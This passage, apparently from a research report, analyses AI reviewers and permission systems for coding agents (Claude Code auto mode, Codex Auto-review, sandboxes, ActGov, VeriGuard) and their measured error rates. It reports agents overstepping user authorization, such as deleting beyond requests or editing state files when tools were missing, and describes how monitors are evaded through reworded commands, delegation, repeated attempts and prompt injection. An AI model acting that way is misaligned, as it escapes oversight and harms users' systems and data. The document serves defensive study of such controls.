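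Claude Code ignores classifier rules in a project's own settings files, because otherwise anyone who can change the repository could add their own exceptions. But the classifier reads `CLAUDE.md`, which is often in the same repository. This is convenient when the file contains a rule such as "never force push", but it also means text from the repository can still reach the classifier, so a team should review changes to that file as carefully as changes to its code.

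Anthropic also changes the defaults. In March, auto mode blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch. It now allows them unless the push breaks another rule. A team that relied on the block would now need an ask rule to get the same pause.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks a command, Claude gets a refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the block. In most sessions, the reason is now just the name of the matching rule, such as `[Data Exfiltration]`. Claude can tell from the name which kind of action to avoid, but not which detail of the command caused the block.

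For the billing request, the obvious safer route is a role that can only read bills. Anthropic reports that Claude either found a safer path or checked with the user in this incident and two others, but doesn't say which it did here. Letting Claude continue after a block makes most wrong blocks tolerable, since it can often rewrite a harmless command or find another way to finish the task. It also gives an agent pursuing a forbidden result more chances to reach it.

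That is why auto mode switches to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Users can't change these limits. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. The total accumulates throughout the session and resets only when it reaches twenty, so an agent can't reset it by mixing in harmless commands.

At launch, an unattended run that had no way to ask a person ended when it reached a limit. Such runs now continue, so a few wrong blocks no longer waste a night's work, but the limit also no longer stops an agent that keeps trying blocked actions.

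### When one agent delegates to another

Claude can hand part of a task to a helper agent, which creates a problem for a classifier that relies on user messages. Inside the helper's session, Claude's instruction takes the place of the user's message. If Claude told a helper to "give finance-reports administrator access" when no person had asked for it, the helper's command would still look fully authorized to the classifier.

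The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the helper starts, while it can still compare the assignment with what the user said, and it can block the delegation. Each of the helper's actions then goes through the same checks as the main agent's, and Claude Code ignores any looser permission mode in the helper's own configuration.

The reviewer checks the helper's finished work because a helper with a harmless assignment may have read hostile text while working. This check can only add a warning, since the helper has already acted.

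Code Mode, another feature, leaves a larger gap. Claude writes a short program that makes several tool calls, and the classifier reviews the program once before it runs. Because the classifier doesn't review each call, it has to predict what the calls will do from the code alone.

### How Codex Auto-review differs

In Codex, the sandbox's limits determine which actions need review, so the billing command would reach the reviewer only because it needs internet access, which the default sandbox blocks. At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning.

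If the user had already given the sandbox full network access, the same command could run without review. The sandbox would detect only a permitted connection to a cloud provider, even though the command created an administrator. By default, Codex can also delete ordinary files in its working folder without review, while Claude Code sends many such deletions to its classifier.

According to Trębacz and colleagues, a separate agent reviews actions because the main agent's training rewards it for finishing the task, so it may treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. OpenAI can also test and improve that decision separately from the rest of Codex.

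The reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI, it typically sees the user's messages, the progress updates Codex has shown the user, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request. It doesn't see Codex's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

With this information, the reviewer could often tell where "job abc123" came from, or learn that a repository is public. But it also reads the agent's explanations and any hostile text in the tool results, both of which Anthropic keeps out. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and AI systems testing Auto-review misled it into approving commands, but they don't say whether this extra material was the cause.

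OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the reviewer weighs risk against permission:

- Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them.
- High-risk actions also need enough authorization from the user, and no deny rule may apply.
- Critical-risk actions get a denial whatever the user has authorized.

The billing command should fail this test whether the reviewer rates it high or critical, because the user had authorized only read access. If the user had asked for an administrator role, the rating would matter, because the reviewer could approve the command if it was rated high but not if it was rated critical. A critical rating therefore works much like a hard deny, except that it depends on the reviewer's judgment of how serious the action is rather than on what kind of action it is.

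If the reviewer crashes, times out, or returns an answer that Codex can't read, the action doesn't run. After a denial, but not after a timeout, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by other means. The agent must then either choose a substantially safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

Codex also counts repeated denials differently from Claude Code. It counts only denials from the last 50 reviews towards its limit of ten, so an agent denied once in every six reviews could continue indefinitely. In Claude Code, the same agent would reach the limit of twenty after 120 reviews. Claude Code is therefore stricter over a long session, whether the agent misbehaves occasionally or makes a few honest mistakes. These Codex limits come from OpenAI's May 2026 documentation, which predates the new version of Auto-review released that summer.

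### What fixed rules can do instead

A company could prevent the billing incident without an AI reviewer by blocking every command that contains `AdministratorAccess`. But this rule would miss a custom role with the same powers under another name, and it would block users who had good reason to create an administrator.

Small differences in how a command is written can defeat such rules. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with `git push` doesn't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing from another folder. OpenAI describes similar rules in Codex, which allow a command, prompt for approval or forbid it based on how the command begins.

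A sandbox is harder to get around because it restricts what a program can reach, however the command is written. Codex's network limits also apply to any other programs that a command starts. OpenAI says these limits reduce, but don't eliminate, the risk that an attacker makes a public web address lead to a machine on the private network.

| Method | What it can take into account | What it can guarantee | What it can miss |
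|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's classifier | The likely effect, the user's request and policies written in prose | An action sent for review doesn't run without a verdict, but the verdict may be wrong | Actions that earlier checks let through, and facts found only in tool results |
| Codex Auto-review | Much the same, plus tool results and the agent's updates | The same | Anything the sandbox already permits |
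| Rules that match commands | The wording of a command | The same command gets the same answer | The same effect written differently, and what the user wanted |
| Sandbox | Which files and network destinations a program can reach | Its limits apply however the command is worded, as far as the sandbox works | What a permitted connection does at the other end |

For the billing case, the most reliable protection would be to give Claude a cloud account that can't grant administrator rights. The cloud provider would then refuse the command even if the classifier approved it. But someone has to set up that account in advance, and a company can't foresee every task that Claude will need permission for.

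The methods also work well together. When Claude Code runs a command in its own sandbox, the command has no network access by default. Claude lists the network addresses the command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. If the classifier approves, the sandbox opens those addresses for that command alone. The classifier can still approve the wrong address, but the command can't connect to any address that wasn't approved.

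## How often AI reviewers are wrong

AI reviewers miss from under 1% to more than 80% of dangerous actions, depending on the test. Most of this variation comes from which cases each test includes. A reviewer that catches nearly every attempt to upload passwords may still approve most deletions that go slightly further than the user asked.

The first figures came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which tested their own reviewers in the spring of 2026. In April, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the first independent test of Claude Code's auto mode. By October, researchers had built several benchmarks around permission, including the one in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The table lists the main results. A dash means the test didn't measure that kind of error.

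| Source and date | Sample | What counted as dangerous | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees | – | – | 0.4% |
| Same | 52 real overeager actions | Actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later | 17% | – |
| Same | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Sending sensitive data to outsiders, often in disguise | 5.7% | – |
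| Trębacz and colleagues (OpenAI), April 2026 | Requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | – | – | 0.9% |
| Same | Synthetic overeager actions | Unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 9.7% | – |
| Same | Synthetic prompt injections | Running an attacker's code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 0.7% | – |
| Same | Harder version of MonitoringBench | Whole runs, caught if the reviewer would reject any one action | 3.9% | – |
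| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 253 actions from 128 ambiguous requests | Actions beyond what the user authorized | 81.0% | 31.9% of the harmless actions reviewed |
| Anthropic with Apollo Research, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Data leaks, safety threats and a broad range of other failures | 12%, then 7% after changes | – |
| Jing and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,215 access requests, three models | Requests that a formal policy forbids | 0.2% to 58% | 1.3% to 23% |

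### The companies' own tests

The 17% is the most informative of Anthropic's figures because it comes from things Claude really tried to do. But the set leaves out any damage that nobody noticed, and it is small. Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions. A standard 95% interval (Wilson's) for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is:

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96*

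The classifier missed 9 of the 52 actions it should have caught, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The interval accounts only for chance. Anthropic also used this set to tune the classifier's first stage and to compare designs, and systems usually do somewhat better on cases used to design them than on new ones.

The second stage of Anthropic's classifier cut wrong blocks by 95%, from 8.5% to 0.4%, but roughly tripled misses. Misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on the overeager actions and from 1.8% to 5.7% on the synthetic leaks.

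OpenAI's miss rates look better, but they come from synthetic cases, because dangerous actions were too rare in the company's own traffic. Trębacz and colleagues don't give the size of these test sets, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate confidence intervals for the miss rates.

A footnote also qualifies the prompt-injection result. The 99.3% catch rate covers three kinds of attack. When OpenAI included the remaining categories, such as destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate fell to 90.2%, which raised the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these actions because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They may well be right, but that would mean that some of the test's labels were wrong and that OpenAI discovered this by examining cases its own product had failed.

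OpenAI measured wrong blocks by checking how often the reviewer approved requests that users had already approved, which was 99.1% of the time. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct refusals, since users also approve things they shouldn't. The figure is therefore a better measure of how often the reviewer blocks what users would allow than of how often it is wrong.

### Why one test found that 81% got through

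Ji and colleagues wrote AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for routine work on servers and deployments, in which the user's goal is clear but its limits are not. An invented example is "clean up the old test environments" when some of them belong to another team. The requests cover four types of task and vary in how clearly they specify the target, the possible extent of the damage and the risk. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each outcome with an answer key. Of the unauthorized actions, 81.0% were not blocked (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

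Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests sampled different things. Anthropic's 52 actions went far enough for a person to object, whereas AmPermBench consists entirely of requests with unclear limits. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about whether the user had consented, and a reviewer with that weakness will do much worse when every case depends on judging consent.

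The benchmark also counted actions that the classifier never saw, which made up 36.8% of the total. These were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. When the expected command-line tool wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the file where the system records its state. This contributed to a miss rate of 92.9% on cleanup tasks.

Agents with working tools may take this route less often. Still, Anthropic exempts these edits because of version control, which is little help if another program acts on the edited file first.

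The classifier's results on the 160 actions it did judge are in some ways more worrying than the 81%. It missed 70.3% of the unauthorized actions and blocked the other 29.7%, but it also blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones. On these requests, a block was therefore practically no evidence that the user hadn't given permission.

Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model, its rules and the information it receives, so these numbers don't describe the current version. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a retest. It tested Claude Code 2.1.288 with the built-in auto mode rules, but used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and replaced the classifier's model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Its results therefore apply more to the design of auto mode than to the product Anthropic ships.

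### Harm that the command doesn't show

Wu, Chen and colleagues studied commands whose effects depend on other files. The command `make clean && make` normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. But a file in the project defines what `clean` does, and it might delete the source code. A reviewer that sees only the command and the conversation can't tell which files the command will delete.

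The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, where only the tool's code differs. In one harmful task, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`, which also replaced a source file with a one-line comment. Auto mode allowed the command, which is understandable because the user had asked for exactly that command.

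In this setup, auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless command in 3.9% of the twins. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without any approval.

On SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode (95% interval 12.2% to 18.0%) and 19.7% without approval (16.6% to 23.1%). The intervals overlap a little. The agent without approval ran outside Claude Code, so the difference may not be entirely due to the reviewer.

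Wu, Chen and colleagues propose running each command first in a disposable copy of the environment, then showing the reviewer what changed. If the reviewer refuses, the system restores the earlier state. They tested this on the same paired tasks:

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
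| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A suspicious reviewer that can't see the effects of actions can prevent a lot of harm, but only by also blocking most of the harmless counterparts of the harmful actions. Predicting the effects helped this reviewer prevent more harm, but it blocked no fewer harmless actions. Observing the effects nearly eliminated the wrong blocks, but allowed slightly more harm than predicting them did.

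The researchers designed both this system and the paired tasks, so an independent test could well give less impressive results. The method works only for effects the system can undo. It can restore a deleted file but can't unsend an email, so the test environment had no network access. A hostile program could also detect a trial run and wait until it ends before doing harm.

### Later tests of auto mode

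Apollo Research ran its tests during a two-week pilot with Anthropic, which doesn't say whether it paid for them. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it, including on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. The fall in misses from 12% to 7% is slightly less reliable, because it combines the unseen attacks with the shared ones. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto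 mode missed a similar share, 11%, of the plainly dangerous commands.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections against Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on July 17, 2026. The test included 72 scenarios, each attempted ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

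| Product and model | With the AI reviewer | With permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Claude Code did far better than Codex here, but the test provides very little evidence about auto mode itself, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without review, which left the reviewer almost nothing to stop. The Codex results are much clearer evidence that a reviewer helped. Attacks succeeded in about 137 of 720 attempts without review and 42 with it.

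Repeating each scenario also makes the sample look larger than it is. If the ten attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, the test is closer to 72 independent cases than to 720. Zero successes in 72 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

The comparison with Codex has other limits. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, so the 5.83% may be out of date.

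Anthropic's third comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

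This shows less than it seems to, because both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions. Suppose manual and auto mode each had 10,000 sessions, 12 of them seriously harmful. If the safety system flagged 190 manual sessions, including those 12, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If it flagged 500 auto mode sessions, including all 12 harmful ones, perhaps because long unattended runs give it more to flag, the share would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as safe even though both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions.

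Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so outsiders can't rule this out. Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. A fairer comparison would randomly assign sessions to each mode and count harm across all of them.

### Can reviewers judge permission?

The benchmark by Jing and colleagues tests permission separately from danger by keeping the action the same and changing only who authorized it. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee has authority to issue it and forbidden once the company withdraws that authority. The benchmark has 50 such scenarios, each with two permitted and two forbidden versions, so a reviewer that always gives the same answer gets half right. Three security experts independently labeled all 200 versions and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest.

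Two of the eight reviewers tested, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, answered all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, which screens text for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. This shows that a general safety filter is a poor substitute for a permission check, since an unauthorized refund contains nothing offensive.

A second set of cases came from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two systems that calculate whether a formal policy permits a request. These separated the better models:

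| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

The larger Qwen model's one wrong approval let a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it, although the policy gave him no access to the folder itself. Requiring Safeguard's approval as well prevented that error, but 171 permitted requests were also rejected. A second required reviewer can only turn approvals into rejections, so whether it helps depends on how many of those approvals were mistakes.

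Some apparent successes came from broken output. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to explain its decisions in a structured format, it stopped all 80 forbidden actions in one run. But 58 of those blocks happened only because the software couldn't read the model's answer, and the model allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted actions. After the researchers enforced the format, the model still stopped every forbidden action and allowed 71 of the permitted ones, an improvement that would not show up in a count of prevented harm alone.

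In these tests, the text shown to the reviewer always included the relevant permission. Real users usually say much less, which also affects the agent's behavior. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran 500 scenarios with permission checks off to see how often agents overstepped. In paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the request included a statement of what the user consented to, but it did in 17.1% of runs without that statement. (This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 17%.) A benchmark that states the limits may therefore make an agent look more careful than it would be with an ordinary request, and the same could be true of a reviewer that reads the request.

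Reviewers are also hard to evaluate because they are tested only on the calls an agent happens to make. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by testing permission systems on calls the agent never made. It uses 10,471 tests generated from 97 ordinary tasks, some with calls the task needs and others with calls it doesn't. In one task, the agent has to raise a rent payment to 1,200. Auto mode, running with Sonnet 5, approved that change and blocked changes to 0 and 0.01. Progent, a research system that writes a policy for each task, allowed all three.

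Sharma and colleagues weight each unnecessary call by the harm it could do:

*leakage = total weight of unnecessary calls allowed ÷ total weight of unnecessary calls tested*

A reversible read that affects only the user has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment to someone else has a weight of 27. A system that wrongly allows one such payment therefore scores as badly as one that allows 27 unnecessary reads. Two of the tested systems had almost the same leakage, but one completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks, so one system can be more useful than another that is equally strict.

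The software around the reviewer may matter as much as the reviewer. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents the same underlying model and the same AI reviewer, Qwen3.8-27B. The project's files contained misleading instructions that presented harmful steps, such as uploading a secret token, as part of the job. Without review, the attack succeeded on 95.6% of the checks for harmful effects. With review, it succeeded on 29.2%, but the share of checks for useful work that passed also fell, from 95.4% to 77.1%.

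| Coding agent | Attack checks that succeeded with review | Useful-work checks that passed with review |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.7% | 95.4% |
| gptme | 45.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Code | 43.3% | 94.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 3.3% | 94.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen Code | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The results most likely vary this much because the products send different actions for review. A reviewer can't block an upload that the product allows without review. A reviewer's error rate in one product may therefore not apply to another. The comparison covers only two tasks, each repeated ten times per product and setting, and it doesn't rank Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reviewers because Zhu and colleagues used neither.

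By contrast, *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) reports that its system blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with no wrong blocks. Fokou tested his own system against deliberate attacks. Recognizing such an attack is often easier than deciding whether the instruction "clean up my branches" covers a branch that a colleague still needs.

### What the error rates mean when danger is rare

Even a reviewer with a low rate of wrong blocks can block far more safe calls than dangerous ones. Suppose agents make 100,000 calls, 100 of them dangerous, and the reviewer has Anthropic's March error rates.

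- It misses 17% of the 100 dangerous calls, so 17 go through and it blocks 83.
- It wrongly blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless calls, or about 400.

The reviewer therefore blocks about 483 calls, and only 83 of them, or 17%, are dangerous. (This 17% also has nothing to do with the miss rate.) In general, if *d* is the share of calls that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *w* the rate of wrong blocks:

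*share of blocks that are correct = d(1 − m) ÷ [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)w]*

The result depends much more on how common danger is than on the exact miss rate. If the true miss rate were 9% or 30%, the ends of the interval around Anthropic's figure, the share of correct blocks would only change to 19% or 15%. Changing the number of dangerous calls has a much larger effect:

| Dangerous calls per 100,000 | Missed | Correctly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
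|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 2 | about 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 100 | 17 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 170 | 830 | 396 | 68% |

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many calls are dangerous in ordinary use. Qu and colleagues built their scenarios to tempt agents into overstepping, so those scenarios can't provide that figure.

The example also makes Anthropic's choice of a two-stage classifier easier to judge. With the first stage alone, the reviewer would miss about 7 dangerous calls instead of 17, but it would wrongly block around 8,500 harmless ones instead of 400. That is about 810 more wrong blocks for each additional dangerous call caught. This could be worthwhile for a company's production database, but few people would accept it while editing a personal website.

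For the same reason, the number of blocks is poor evidence that a reviewer is useful. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". That may be true, but if a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Someone would have to read the blocked commands to find out whether they should have been blocked.

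Misses are much harder to check. In the example, 17 of the roughly 99,500 approved calls were dangerous, so a person who picked approved calls at random would have to read about 5,900 to find one.

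## How AI systems draft policies for agents

Suppose a company writes a rule that its AI agent may not send email to addresses outside the company. Software can't enforce that rule until someone decides which addresses belong to the company, whether copying someone in counts as sending, and what to do with a message that has recipients both inside and outside the company. In several recent systems, a language model proposes answers to these questions and a person reviews them.

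### What goes in and what comes out

A model can draft the email rule from four kinds of material:

- Tool descriptions list what the agent can do, for example that a tool called `send_email` has the fields `to`, `cc` and `bcc`.
- Written company rules, such as a security handbook or a design document, set out what the company wants.
- Records of normal work show what the rule shouldn't break, such as a weekly report to an outside accountant.
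- Records of past failures show what earlier rules missed, such as a prompt injection that made the agent send out a customer list.

The draft can take several forms. A plain-language rule goes into the instructions of another AI model, which applies it to each action. A formal rule is written in a restricted language that ordinary software evaluates. Executable code can handle more complicated conditions but is harder to check for mistakes.

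### How ActGov drafts and checks a policy

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe a research system that produces formal rules. It works in five steps:

1. The system reduces each possible action to a fixed set of facts. For an email, these include whether the action sends data outward and where the recipient's address came from. Ordinary code works out most of the facts. For a few, a language model picks an answer from a short list, such as "explicit user target", "untrusted injected content" or "unknown".
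2. A language model proposes rules about these facts, using tool specifications, records of ordinary tasks and records of attacks. Its instructions let it use attack records to add restrictions, but never to grant permissions. This is a sensible precaution, since an attacker wrote part of those records.
3. Z3, a program that solves logical problems, searches for a case in which the proposed rules would violate an invariant. An invariant is a statement that should hold in every case, and people have to supply it beforehand.
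4. If Z3 finds such a case, the model revises the rules and Z3 searches again.
5. An administrator confirms the finished policy, and the system freezes it.

The policy has three layers. The first limits each task to the tools it needs, the second bans certain actions in every task, and the third holds back uncertain actions until a condition is met, such as a person's approval. Once the policy is in force, a language model still supplies a few of the facts, but it no longer takes part in the decision.

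### Checking the email rule

A simplified version of the email rule shows what the search in step 3 can find. Suppose the system records three facts about each email: whether the `to`, `cc` and `bcc` fields contain an outside address. The model drafts this rule:

`deny if action = send_email and to_outside`

A busy administrator could easily approve it. But the company has also stated an invariant: if any field of an email contains an outside address, the verdict must be "deny". Z3 then looks for a counterexample:

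*∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)*

Here *r* is a combination of facts and *v* is a verdict. The formula can be satisfied exactly when there is a possible combination of facts (*Domain*) for which the policy (*P*) gives a verdict that violates the invariant (*A*).

An email can have an outside address in `to`, `cc`, `bcc`, or any combination of them, which makes seven cases. The draft blocks the four with an outside address in `to` but allows the three with one only in `cc`, only in `bcc`, or only in those two. Z3 would report that the formula is "satisfiable" and give one of these three cases as an example. The model could then extend the rule to all three fields.

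On the next search, Z3 would report "unsatisfiable", which means that no combination of facts meets all the conditions of the search. This is the desired result, because it shows that the policy never violates the invariant. A person could check eight combinations by hand, but ActGov uses dozens of facts, which produce far too many combinations for that.

The agent could still leak the company's information. It could set up a forwarding rule that copies an employee's incoming mail to a private account, share a document with an outside address, or put confidential details in a calendar invitation. None of these uses `send_email`, so Z3 would still report "unsatisfiable". The draft doesn't mention forwarding, so Z3 would find that gap immediately, but only if someone thought to add an invariant about forwarding rules.

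The facts a policy relies on can also be wrong. An address like `project-team@example.com` looks internal, but the mailing list behind it may include contractors. A policy that treats the address as internal would then rely on a false fact, even if it applied the rule correctly.

An unsatisfiable result covers only the invariants that people stated and the facts that the system records, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that it "guarantees the absence of conflicting rules or exploitable loopholes". The result also doesn't show that the policy is useful, because a policy that blocks every email would satisfy the invariant too.

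### What ActGov's policies blocked

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two collections of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, in which the agent faces prompt injections. They built the policies from half of the attack cases and tested them on the other half. In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, with human review. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent:

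| Test | Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Drafted by GPT-5.5, with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Drafted by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without human review | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Drafted by GPT-5.5, with human review | 75.5% | 0% |

On AgentDyn, the reviewed policy cut successful attacks from about 24 to about 2 in 280 attempts, but it also made the agent fail more than a fifth of the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete. Task completion on AgentDyn fell much less for three other agents, by between zero and about three percentage points.

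The comparison doesn't show how much the review helped, because a different model drafted the policy without human review, in half as many rounds and with half as much material to learn from. The researchers also adjusted the drafting instructions during the main experiment.

Two weaker models also drafted policies without human review. Attacks succeeded no more often than before under these policies, but the agent completed only 31.7% of ordinary tasks with one model's policies and 28.3% with the other's.

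The tests also rest on the assumption that the user's request is trustworthy and that all problems come from outside, so they provide little evidence about overeager actions.

### Writing the policy as code

*VeriGuard*, a 2025 paper by Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues at Google, uses a language model to write the policy as a Python function. The instructions to the model include a version of the email rule as an example.

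VeriGuard first looks for ambiguities in the request, which the user can resolve. For the email rule, it might ask whether a subsidiary's addresses count as internal, or whether the rule covers forwarding. These questions are more likely to reveal a missing invariant than the later formal check. But VeriGuard can run without a user, and then a model answers the questions with whatever interpretation seems most plausible.

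The system then generates ordinary software tests and corrects the function until it passes them. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove a statement of this form:

*{conditions before} policy {conditions after}*

If a function's preconditions hold when it starts, its postconditions must hold when it finishes. For the email rule, the precondition could be that the function receives every recipient's address, and the postcondition could be that it returns "allow" only if every address ends in `@example.com`. A draft that left out the `@` would also accept addresses at `notexample.com`. A good test could catch this mistake, and so could the proof, if Nagini can express the postcondition.

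The proof doesn't establish that the first condition holds. While the agent works, a language model extracts the addresses from the agent's inputs and outputs and passes them to the function. If the agent writes "send this to Dana" and the model picks the wrong Dana, the function checks the wrong address.

A language model also writes the conditions that Nagini proves. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only sound if the user checks that those conditions match what they meant. The correction loop stops after a set number of attempts even if the proof hasn't succeeded, so an administrator should check whether it did.

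The researchers tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which contains four kinds of simulated attack. The table gives the average results with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| A model judges each action directly | 0% | 40.2% |
| VeriGuard, blocking the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| VeriGuard, blocking only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
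| VeriGuard, asking the agent for a new plan without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| VeriGuard, blocking the tool call and asking for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

The formal proof probably contributed little to the strong results of VeriGuard's best version. A simpler defense, in which a model judged actions directly, also stopped every attack, and the agent completed about as many tasks with it as when VeriGuard only blocked actions. The agent completed many more tasks when VeriGuard told it which rule it had violated and asked for another plan. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof, so the benchmark couldn't show whether the proof prevents any further attacks.

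In two other tests, VeriGuard enforced access rules. It made no errors when deciding which hospital records different staff could see. On web tasks, it stopped at least 99% of forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of its blocks were mistakes, depending on the model.

### Writing the policy in plain language

Companies often already have the rules they need, but these are scattered through documents that weren't written for AI systems. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tried to extract them. Their system reads design documents and code, picks out sentences that restrict what an application may accept or produce, and links them to examples. A second AI agent checks each rule. The system then turns the rules and examples into instructions for another model, which judges the application's inputs and outputs.

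A security engineer reviews these instructions before anyone uses them. The engineer can approve them, reject them so that the system has to generate them again from corrected material, or request changes to the text. Requesting changes is quicker, but it leaves the underlying extracted rules unchanged, so a correction could disappear the next time the system generates the instructions.

Kholkar and Ahuja, of the data-storage company Pure Storage, tested the system on two internal applications, one for human resources and one for security operations. Security engineers wrote reference policies for comparison. The best model found 53.3% of the reference rules for the first application and 19.4% for the second. The other three models found between 2.8% and 17.8%.

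Those are poor results for a system meant to turn documents into protection. A reviewer can spot a badly worded rule by reading the draft, but has to know the original documents to notice that a rule is missing. The engineers asked for changes to both sets of instructions, which the company deployed after what Kholkar and Ahuja call minimal changes. Kholkar and Ahuja don't say how many missing rules the engineers added.

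Kholkar and Ahuja then tested how well models applied the instructions, using 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each application. GPT-4o classified 68% to 73% correctly. The researchers consider this useful for a first line of defense that passes ambiguous cases to people. But if roughly three in ten decisions are wrong, those people will have many cases to review.

One example also shows how much a drafted policy depends on its source documents. The human resources policy allows the request "Send to sample@gmail.com" because it classifies the address as anonymized personal data. The request would violate the email rule, but the human resources policy covers whether a request exposes someone's personal data, not whether the recipient works for the company.

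### Deciding which tools a rule covers

A broad rule such as "never send or publish information" is quick to write, but the software has to work out which tools send or publish something. In a system Yan built, Claude Sonnet 5 does this by reading each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and labeling what the tool can do.

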